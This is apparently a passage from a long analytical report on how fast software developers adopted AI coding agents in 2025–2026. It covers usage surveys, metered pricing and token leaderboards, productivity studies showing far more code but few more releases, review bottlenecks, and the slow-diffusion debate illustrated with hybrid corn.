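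The gap is partly due to what the questions asked. The 81% includes researchers who had tried a chatbot only once, while the 20% includes only those who used a command-line agent more than once a week. It leaves out people who used agents only through desktop apps. Still, 20% is low compared with the 37% of Stack Overflow's respondents who used agents every day in April, even though daily use is a stricter test.

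Being able to write code was not enough to make people adopt coding agents. Among the social scientists who used AI but not coding agents, 77% already had it generate code. They had work that agents could do and some ability to judge the result, but they were still copying code out of a chat window.

Use of agents also varied much more between fields than use of AI in general. Agents were used by 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists, but only 6% of researchers in public health and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the share among tenured professors. Junior researchers are more likely to handle the data and code themselves, so an agent fits into work they are already doing.

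Skill does not explain all the differences. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and a gap remained among researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage.

Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered paid Claude accounts. The offer probably attracted people who were curious about AI, but it may also have attracted people who did not yet have a subscription, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 20%. Either way, economists reached 39% in a job where people mostly choose their own tools and few employers are likely to track their token use.

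The results are quite different for people who already use an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names and vocabulary. It also assessed whether users had achieved what they set out to do. A success counted as "verified" only if there was also firm evidence, such as a passing test, a commit or the user's explicit approval.

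| Users | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that changed code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that changed code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all kinds of session | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert at the task, all kinds of session | 28–33% | 91–92% |

People in other occupations did nearly as well as software engineers, and managers did slightly better. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. In Anthropic's study, for example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a script must apply when it reconciles accounts. The study also classes an experienced engineer as a beginner when they use an unfamiliar programming language for the first time.

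Most of the benefit came from knowing the subject reasonably well, and deep expertise added little. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having written any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

The study cannot show that anyone could use a coding agent, because the accountants and lawyers in the data had all chosen to try Claude Code and had got it running. Programmers may also attempt harder tasks, and people who can't read code may approve a program with faults they haven't noticed. But programmers are more likely to run tests and save commits, which count as evidence of success, so the measure may favour them.

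Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if people outside software believe they can use it. It also used one of its own models to grade the sessions. Both are reasons to suspect bias in its analysis of the sessions. Its survey of social scientists is less open to that suspicion, because it found that 80% of interested researchers did not use coding agents regularly, a result unlikely to help promote them.

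Daniotti et al. studied an earlier period, when people mostly used autocomplete and chatbots. They compared each US developer's commits across quarters up to the end of 2024 to see whether developers produced more when AI wrote more of their code. An increase from zero to 29% in the share of functions written by AI was associated with 3.6% more commits. The figure was 6.2% for experienced developers, and there was no statistically significant effect for early-career developers.

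Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for a larger share of their code than the most experienced developers did. If measured gains drove adoption, the most experienced developers should have used it more. Beginners may value AI for other reasons, such as help with tasks they couldn't finish alone, which a count of commits would not fully capture. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes. They also note that errors in detecting AI-written code lower their estimates, so beginners may have had gains too small for the study to detect.

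Skill therefore seems to affect how much people gain from AI more than whether they use it. Outside software, the obstacle to using agents has been the difficulty of getting started, and vendors can remove much of that difficulty. Anthropic released Cowork, its agent for office work, only about a month before the survey of social scientists, and OpenAI's desktop app for Codex came later still.

### Why AI companies put coding first

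AI companies employ large numbers of programmers, who use the products they build. According to 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, Anthropic says that AI generates 90% of the code written by most of its team. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI wrote up to 30% of the company's code, and its chief technology officer expects that share to reach 95% by 2030. Business Insider puts Google's share at as much as 75%. All three companies sell coding tools and may count differently. But if the figures are roughly right, thousands of engineers at each vendor find faults in its tools before customers do.

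Companies that use AI heavily can also collect data for training. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, quotes an engineer at Meta who suspected that the company ranked employees by AI use to encourage more of it, and so collect more records of real work for training its next coding model. This was one employee's guess. A hospital or law firm would find it much harder to train AI on its staff's work, because the records contain patients' or clients' confidential information.

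Vendors had a commercial reason to concentrate on coding as well as a personal one, because customers were willing to pay for coding tools. In WBUR's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026), the journalist Tim Fernholz called these tools AI's "killer app thus far" and said they were what people want to spend money on.

The vendors' effort matters because better products seem to have set off the rapid growth of early 2026. Within a few weeks in late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models that greatly improved their coding tools. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic by June, wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at major technology companies said in February that they had stopped writing code.

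However, vendor effort and checkable output partly overlap as explanations, because the same effort would probably have achieved less in work that is harder to score automatically.

### From flat fees to metered use

Until 2026, many developers paid a fixed monthly fee for AI coding tools. Within the plan's limits, another task cost them nothing, so they could give an agent a job even if it was likely to fail. This encouraged them to use agents for things they would not have paid for separately.

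Agents made flat fees expensive for vendors, since one long task can use far more computing power than a day of autocomplete. GitHub had limited Copilot users by counting certain requests, regardless of how much text the model processed for each. GitHub (2026) announced that from June 1 every plan would instead include a monthly allowance of credits, deducted according to the tokens used and the listed price for each model. Customers on paid plans could buy more. GitHub called the change a step towards a "sustainable, reliable" business.

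Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reports that before the change, Microsoft had paused new sign-ups for Copilot's individual and student plans. Anthropic also moved from a flat fee to charging by use, and The Information reports that many firms are struggling with the new system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March that his company expected to sell intelligence like electricity or water, to people who would "buy it from us on a meter".

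These changes suggest that heavy users had been paying less than it cost to serve them, but not how much less. Light users may have been paying more than they cost. Vendors were also short of capacity. Gergely reports that GitHub and Anthropic had begun to limit less profitable individual users to serve businesses, whose spending had often risen tenfold within months.

Businesses have kept buying AI coding tools, even at metered prices. Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for them in four months, according to Angelo (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) found this unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool.

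That limit is still generous. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, a tool that costs $1,500 a month pays for itself once it saves 15 hours a month, or about 43 minutes per working day. If it saves less time than that, it could still be worth using if the engineer spent less on it. Metering therefore gives companies a reason to stop wasteful use, but little reason to give up agents.

Cheaper models may not reduce customers' bills much. Angelo cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running highly sophisticated models will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner expects customers to benefit less, because agents use many more tokens per task and vendors will keep part of the saving.

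### Targets and leaderboards

Employers had meanwhile been encouraging developers to use more AI, sometimes by ranking them. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, either because an employer rewards it or to look good. In 2025, Shopify, an e-commerce company, built the earliest token leaderboard that Gergely knows of. An employee at Meta ranked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend".

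Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely calculates that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or about $10,600 per employee, but thinks Meta might have paid little more than $100 million, or about $1,200 each. Engineers at Meta told him that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that careless AI code seemed to have caused some outages. Meta removed the leaderboard soon after The Information reported on it.

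At other companies, developers worried more about seeming to lag behind than about coming first. Microsoft had tracked individual token use since January, and one software engineer there admitted to asking AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it build features that would never be used. The engineer also gave agents jobs that would have been much quicker to do by hand. Salesforce showed employees a minimum expected spend of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on the code editor Cursor. Some employees looked up what their colleagues had spent and aimed slightly above the average.

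Gergely's sources are anonymous and he does not say how common such behaviour was. But the incentive is obvious, and some companies' own actions support his account. Amazon closed a leaderboard after employees gamed it, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). LeadDev quotes an email in which the Microsoft executive Jay Parikh told staff, "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for." Rogelberg's *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (2026) reports that even Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells coding agents, said technology companies had got "carried away".

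Some of the encouragement to use AI heavily came from people with a financial interest in it. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* notes that Sequoia Capital, an investment firm it links to this promotion, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. IBM suggests that the promoters had a reason to be eager, not that they were insincere.

Leaderboards did not always cause waste. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were building, which would have exposed anyone who was just wasting tokens. Shopify later renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also automatically cut off people whose spending suddenly jumped, which caught runaway agents.

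*Business Insider*'s series on the upheaval, "The Great Coding Reset", opened in June 2026 with an article that called software engineers "patient zero in a grand workplace experiment". The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026) summarises the series as a quick boom and collapse, with leaderboards in early May, doubts about costs at Uber and Amazon later that month, and cost-cutting in June. However, companies' willingness to pay for unlimited use collapsed, while developers' use of AI did not. The boom also began well before May, since Shopify's leaderboard dated from 2025 and Microsoft's from January.

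The people in the opening article seem to have needed little pushing. Kent Dodds, who left PayPal in 2019 to teach software engineers, has no employer to impress. In January he used an agent to build a tool for his students that might otherwise have taken him weeks.

### Using AI to please the manager

Later surveys suggest that pressure was common. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) reported that developers were using AI to keep managers happy. The story appears to be based on a survey by Adaptavist, a software consultancy, of 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. *'Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology'* (Woollacott, 2026) covered the survey the same day.

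*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) had reported many of the results in October. Of the respondents, 52% said they used AI more often than necessary because their organisation expected it, and 47% said they were judged on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work. AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance for 58%, and 37% worried they could lose their job if they did not use it.

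Sugue says the survey suggests that half of developers use AI "mainly" to show management that they are adopting it, but the 52% figure doesn't support that. A developer who uses AI for twenty tasks a week, two of them for show, uses it more than necessary but has other reasons for most of that use.

Many of the respondents did dislike AI. Given the choice, 41% would remove AI agents from the workforce and 33% would rid the world of AI. Agents may fit these developers' tools but not what they enjoy about the job, and 40% of respondents said AI was making software development less enjoyable. Some of them would presumably use AI less if nobody were watching. But people can wish a technology did not exist and still use it because their competitors do.

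In a survey for the software company Harness, 54% of developers feared performance evaluations linked to their use of AI, according to IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data*. That fear could lead developers to use AI more, but also to exaggerate their use in surveys.

There is also good evidence that many developers want to use AI. METR tried to repeat an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, but couldn't because too many developers refused to take part. The experiment required them to do some of the work without AI, and *Coders are refusing to work without AI* (2026) quotes METR's explanation that "they do not wish to work without AI". Their refusal is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because they gave up a place in the study to keep using AI.

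Many developers also say they would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise, as Hale (2026) reported in December in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*. The choice was hypothetical, and developers whose employers reward AI use have a reason to want more of it.

Looi and Quinn found that a company's AI policy did not predict whether its developers planned to use AI more. They argue that companies usually write policies after enthusiasts have shown that the tools work. The finding is only weak evidence about pressure from employers, because a policy can set rules on what staff may do with AI rather than a target for how many tokens they use.

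### How much use would remain?

Removing the pressure would probably reduce the number of tokens used most, the share of AI-written code less, and the number of developers who use AI hardly at all. If someone asks an agent for a feature and then throws it away, the tokens are still counted, but a search of commits would miss the code because it never reaches a finished project.

By a rough calculation, if the 52% who overuse AI in the Adaptavist survey would halve their use without the pressure, and they now use it as much as everyone else, total use would fall by 26%. The same fall among the web developers who said AI wrote 56% of their code in 2026 would lower that share to about 41%, still well above the 28% they reported for 2025. The share could fall further if overusers use AI more than average. It could also fall less, because halving their use is a large cut to assume and much of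 what they do for show never becomes code.

Most open-source projects aren't subject to employers' targets, yet agents had spread to about a quarter of active GitHub projects by February 2026. Instruction files for agents, or settings that hide them, were only slightly more common in Meta's and Amazon's public projects than in the sample as a whole (12%), though they were much more common in Microsoft's. If leaderboards were the main reason for using agents, Meta and Amazon should have been further ahead, but their private code may look different and their leaderboards may have come later.

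The end of cheap, unlimited use is a more direct test, but it has only just begun. By August 2026, Copilot's new prices had been in force for two months, and Meta and Amazon had closed their leaderboards. Gallup still found daily AI use in the US technology industry well above its level in late 2025, but it could have been even higher in May, before the new prices. A developer can also use AI every day while spending much less on it, so hours of use or spending per developer would show the effect of prices more clearly.

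## Has fast adoption produced much more finished software?

Fast adoption has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, AI coding tools led to 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. A study of 718 firms found that coding agents increased the amount of code, but it found no clear increase in completed work. People still have to decide what to build and check the result, which limits how much a team can finish. AI has begun to do some of the checking, and neither result covers the newest models.

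### How much faster is a single task?

The first experiments measured how quickly developers completed tasks. In three field experiments, Cui and colleagues found that AI autocomplete raised developers' productivity by about 26%.

In the best-known trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covered 246 tasks by 16 developers, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

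This trial, run by METR, is now mainly of historical interest. It ended in June 2025, and it included so few developers that the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39%. The gap between developers' estimates and their measured times still matters, because most later figures for time saved come from asking people.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR believes the real gain was probably larger, because the developers most enthusiastic about AI refused to join and many of those who did join left out some of their tasks. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, for fear of having to do it by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour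 to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

A large gain in speed may add less value than it seems to. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. Building that dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day would be a large speedup, but it would add little value.

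METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the value.

### From lines of code to releases

To measure what happened to the extra code, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used Copilot. They followed more than 100,000 developers from before they adopted an AI tool until about seven months after.

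They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. By 2025, many developers who showed no sign of using AI were probably using it, so a comparison within the same year would have understated AI's effect. The comparison developer also had to have opened a pull request on the matching day. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, and without this condition the study would have counted the extra activity as an effect of the tool.

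The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
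| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The last column is the sum of the others. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers had all of these gains. The sums are also easy to misquote. In their June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast an eightfold increase in lines of code with 30% more releases, but the eightfold increase is for interactive agents alone, which raised releases by 20%. The other 10 points came from autocomplete.

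Adopters might have become more productive anyway. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and the packaging tool Docker. Adopters of both had a burst of activity that soon faded, leaving Docker's adopters with 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the method exaggerates by roughly 23 percentage points at most. The 109% rise for interactive agents is much too large to explain this way.

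The percentages measure the average developer's gain, not the growth in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. The difference matters here because interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

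The estimate for releases is the least reliable in the table. It includes only people who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, which leaves about 2,800 of more than 17,000 Claude Code users. It therefore omits anyone who published a first release with AI's help. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but by about 1% or less among users of Codex and of GitHub's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code is better at increasing releases or attracted more capable developers.

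### More apps, but no more use of them

App stores offer a separate check because they record both when an app appears and whether anyone uses it. Demirer and colleagues found that developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the monthly number had been falling for years and was 42,000 in January 2025, but it recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no comparable increase.

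Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total stayed roughly level on the Apple and Google stores and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues go slightly too far when they infer that the extra apps did not even help people find ones that suited them better. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rose from 10,500 to 14,000. People may have been dividing the same amount of attention among more apps, some of which suited them better.

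The extra apps could be worse than earlier ones, or just as good but hard to find among so many others. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. Three months is also a short time for a new app to gain users.

### A formula for bottlenecks

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. A pull request, for example, needs both code and someone to check it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. It is high for butter and margarine, and zero for left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for code and human work, which is close to the value for shoes.

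A simplified version has one stage and gives the two inputs equal weight. Let x be the amount of AI-assisted input compared with its level before AI, and suppose people do as much work as before. Output, also compared with its earlier level, is then:

output = (0.5x^-3 + 0.5)^(-1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles x, then x^-3 is 1/8, the sum in brackets is 0.5625, and output is 1.21, a rise of 21%. If AI raises x tenfold, output rises 26%. As x grows further, the first term shrinks towards zero and output approaches 0.5^(-1/3), or 1.26, so no increase in AI-assisted input can raise output by more than 26%.

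In their calibration, Demirer and colleagues give the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. If autocomplete raises lines of code by 228%, their formula predicts increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%, respectively.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because Demirer and colleagues chose the weight and the elasticity to match these same results. The comparison with interactive agents is more informative. If these agents only wrote code, the formula predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%. Releases rose by 20%, so the agents probably also helped with the later steps.

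The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that people don't move their time from one stage to another. If a developer used to spend half the week coding and AI made coding instant, they could spend twice as long on everything else. In the equal-weights version, the maximum output would then be 2 × 1.26, or 2.52 times the original level, a rise of 152% instead of 26%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether developers spend the saved time finishing more software or writing more code.

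Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a similar formula but lets people shift their time between tasks, and gets a much more optimistic result. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if they had previously spent half their time coding, each researcher's total output rose about 2.8-fold. Kwa also argues that the elasticity must be at least 0.5. If it were lower, AI would need to have made coding more than 23 times as fast for Anthropic's researchers to produce eight times the code, and they would now be spending less than 17% of their time coding.

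Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Both assumptions are doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. If the same is true at Anthropic, Kwa estimates that the gain is about twofold. Kwa still thinks 2.5-fold is reasonable and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

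Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is almost the same as the increase Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents on GitHub. Kwa infers from Anthropic's increase that output more than doubled, while Demirer and colleagues counted releases and found 20% more. Both results could be right, because Anthropic's researchers have better models than most developers do and produce research as well as software. But a count of releases is better evidence about finished software than an inference from the amount of code.

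### Completed work inside firms

Many public GitHub projects are hobbies, and companies may be better at turning code into products. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. Their data cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code, calendars and task-tracking systems.

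The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet adopted it. This comparison works if the two groups would have developed in the same way without AI. That is plausible if the delays came from the checks and approvals, but less so if the fastest-growing firms were also the most eager to adopt AI.

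After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The increases with coding assistants were smaller, at 12% and 5%, and could be due to chance.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed issues, the tasks that a team closes once the code is in use, and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly. For agents, the results rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, but not a smaller one, so at most about half of the rise in pull requests became completed work, and possibly none of it did. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average, which suggests that teams were not tackling bigger issues.

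The extra code seems to have been delayed in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. If a firm opens 23% more pull requests and each needs 11.8% more rounds, its reviewers must do about 38% more rounds in total.

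Chen and Stratton found far smaller gains in code than Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, probably for two reasons. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that has adopted AI, including engineers who rarely use it, whereas Demirer and colleagues followed individual users. The GitHub averages also give a person who commits code once a week as much weight as a full-time professional.

A firm could be more productive without finishing more software if it did the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no change in employment that they could attribute to AI. For agents, they rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. If the number of engineers fell by that much and output stayed the same, output per engineer would rise by 16%.

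Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, did find that US employment in jobs that involve a lot of programming has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT came out, and they show that slow growth in the industries that employ coders does not explain this. The two results are compatible. If all firms became more cautious about hiring at the same time, comparing early and late adopters would not reveal it. But the slowdown began long before coding agents spread, so it is weak evidence that agents let firms manage with fewer engineers.

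### Decide, execute, deliver

Narayanan and Kapoor have a broader explanation for why so little of the extra code becomes finished software. They compare software engineering to a sandwich with three layers, which they call decide, execute and deliver. Delivering includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI has compressed execution and left the other two layers mostly unchanged. Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which people can't acquire much faster than before.

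Narayanan and Kapoor claim that better models will not change this. When AI becomes good enough to make some decision, every competitor can delegate it too, so delegating it no longer gives a company an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. At the other end, a team that releases important software without understanding it risks destroying the company. Even if AI became reliable enough to remove that risk, society could still hold people responsible through laws and professional norms. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that making the middle layer instant and perfect would now change little.

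The computer scientist Fred Brooks made part of this argument 40 years ago in "No Silver Bullet". He distinguished the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages, from the essential difficulty of working out exactly what a program should do. He argued that better tools remove only the accidental difficulties, and he expected the same of AI.

The argument about decisions is a good explanation of why companies will still employ people to make them, but a less convincing one of why those companies won't finish more software. If a team can hand AI the kinds of decisions it made last year and spend the time on harder ones, its products should at least get better, even if it doesn't release more of them.

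Checking software and being responsible for it are separable tasks, though the argument about delivery combines them. A head of engineering is already responsible for code written by hundreds of people and reads very little of it. Companies could keep a person accountable for every release while that person spends far less time on each one, provided the checks are good enough. GitHub has already put a large rewrite into use without anyone reading all of it, though in that case the old program showed what the new one should do. The time delivery takes therefore depends partly on how good AI becomes at testing and review.

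### Can AI take over review and testing?

The bottleneck has moved from writing code to the later stages of producing software. Autonomous agents can open pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues found that they raised pull requests by about twice as much as commits. They therefore think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as AI reaches the later stages. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also expects bottlenecks to delay the gains until firms reorganise and the tools improve.

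Companies are already trying to automate review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which 47% said their organisation relied on coding agents to review the code those same agents had written. Yet 45% still named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing them. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it benefits if people think human reviewers can't cope.

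AI review is less common on GitHub. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and an AI had reviewed, roughly 9% of the agent-written pull requests in the data. The first AI review usually arrived within minutes, so speed is not the obstacle, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the review.

Many public projects avoid the bottleneck by skipping review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get any review, although the gap was shrinking. Projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month of the data. The owner of a hobby project can accept an agent's work without asking anyone, while an engineer at a company usually needs a colleague's approval, which would explain why Chen and Stratton's findings in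 firms look like the opposite.

Skipping review increases the amount of merged code without improving the software. A reviewer might have caught the insecure patterns that Baumann and colleagues found in agents' commits. AI can remove the bottleneck only if its reviews catch enough faults that people can safely spend less time reviewing.

Firms can also ease the bottleneck without better AI. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blames part of the problem on ways of working that predate AI. He recommends smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving people from writing code to the end of the process, where work is piling up. Shifting time this way raises the ceiling in the formula from 26% to 152%. Demirer and colleagues' low figure for releases suggests that most developers had not made this shift by early 2026.

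### Better software, private software and newer models

None of these studies measures quality well. A release that fixes one spelling mistake counts the same as one that adds a year's worth of features. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, suggests that engineers may be using the time they save to test more or clean up old code. That would eventually benefit customers, but it would not raise the number of completed issues. The counts could also overstate AI's benefit, if teams are finishing the same number of issues with code that will be harder to maintain.

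The evidence is also limited on software that companies build for their own use. Demirer and colleagues studied only public projects and public app stores. Chen and Stratton included private code, but only at firms that pay to have their engineers' work analysed, and they could not tell how useful the result was. A small tool that an accountant builds with an agent and uses every week would appear in neither study. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that internal software may have more room to grow than consumer apps. Phone apps compete for people's limited attention, while most companies still have plenty of manual work that a program could do.

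The results are also somewhat old. All the agent users in the GitHub study had started by the end of 2025, and the data end in March 2026. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. At Anthropic, according to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. In the public code of OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, so they are rough.

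All of these measure code. Chen and Stratton provide more recent evidence on finished work in the November 2026 revision of their paper, which includes data up to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and still supports the view that developers are producing code faster than they can read it. If better models start to relieve this bottleneck, completed issues and releases should begin to catch up with pull requests, and review times should fall without a rise in faults.

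## Does one fast sector fit the slow-diffusion view or count against it?

Software's rapid adoption of AI counts against the slow-diffusion view if the view means that every sector adopts AI slowly, but fits it if the view means that each sector moves as fast as its own barriers allow. History supports the second reading, since hybrid corn and electric motors spread quickly in some places and industries and much later in others. But a view that allows for both fast and slow sectors is hard to disprove unless its supporters predict which sectors will be fast.

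### Two versions of the view

The slow-diffusion view can be read in two ways. In the uniform version, people and organisations everywhere need decades to change how they work, so no sector can get far ahead of the rest. In the barrier version, the delay comes from obstacles that differ between sectors, such as regulation, the consequences of mistakes and the difficulty of checking AI's output.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute has some passages that suggest diffusion is slow in every sector and others that allow for faster sectors. They describe the speed of diffusion as "inherently limited" by how fast individuals, organisations and institutions can adapt, and say that past general-purpose technologies took "decades, not years" to spread. Neither statement exempts any sector. But they also discuss high-consequence tasks separately, predict that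 slow diffusion will remain the norm for those tasks, and expect AI's effects on "different timescales in different sectors". They explain the differences by noting that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers have to learn what works in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say they expected uneven diffusion before coding agents took off, but they did not predict that software would lead.

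The two versions can be combined, since habits may set a minimum time for any change and other barriers may add to it. In that case, software shows roughly how short the minimum can be, at least for adoption. Daily use of agents among respondents to Stack Overflow's survey rose from 14% to 37% in about a year.

### Corn in Iowa and Alabama

The classic study of uneven diffusion is about a crop. Hybrid corn grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing selected lines, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than traditional corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in some parts of the United States switched to it so much earlier and faster than others. He fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the records for each area:

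share of corn acreage = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × years))

The number a determines when the curve begins to rise, and b determines how steeply. If b is 1, the share climbs from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years. If b is 0.5, the same climb takes eight. A start, a speed and a ceiling then describe each area's history, and Griliches could look for the causes of each of the three separately. The table is based on his shorter account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960).

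| | Early or high | Late or low | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (10% of acreage) | 1936 in parts of Iowa | After 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia | Seed companies went first to the largest and cheapest markets to enter |
| Speed | Iowa and its neighbours | Parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta | Farmers gained more per acre and had more acres of corn |
| Ceiling | Close to 100% in most of the Midwest | 30–60% in western Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota | Hybrids did not pay on poor, dry land |

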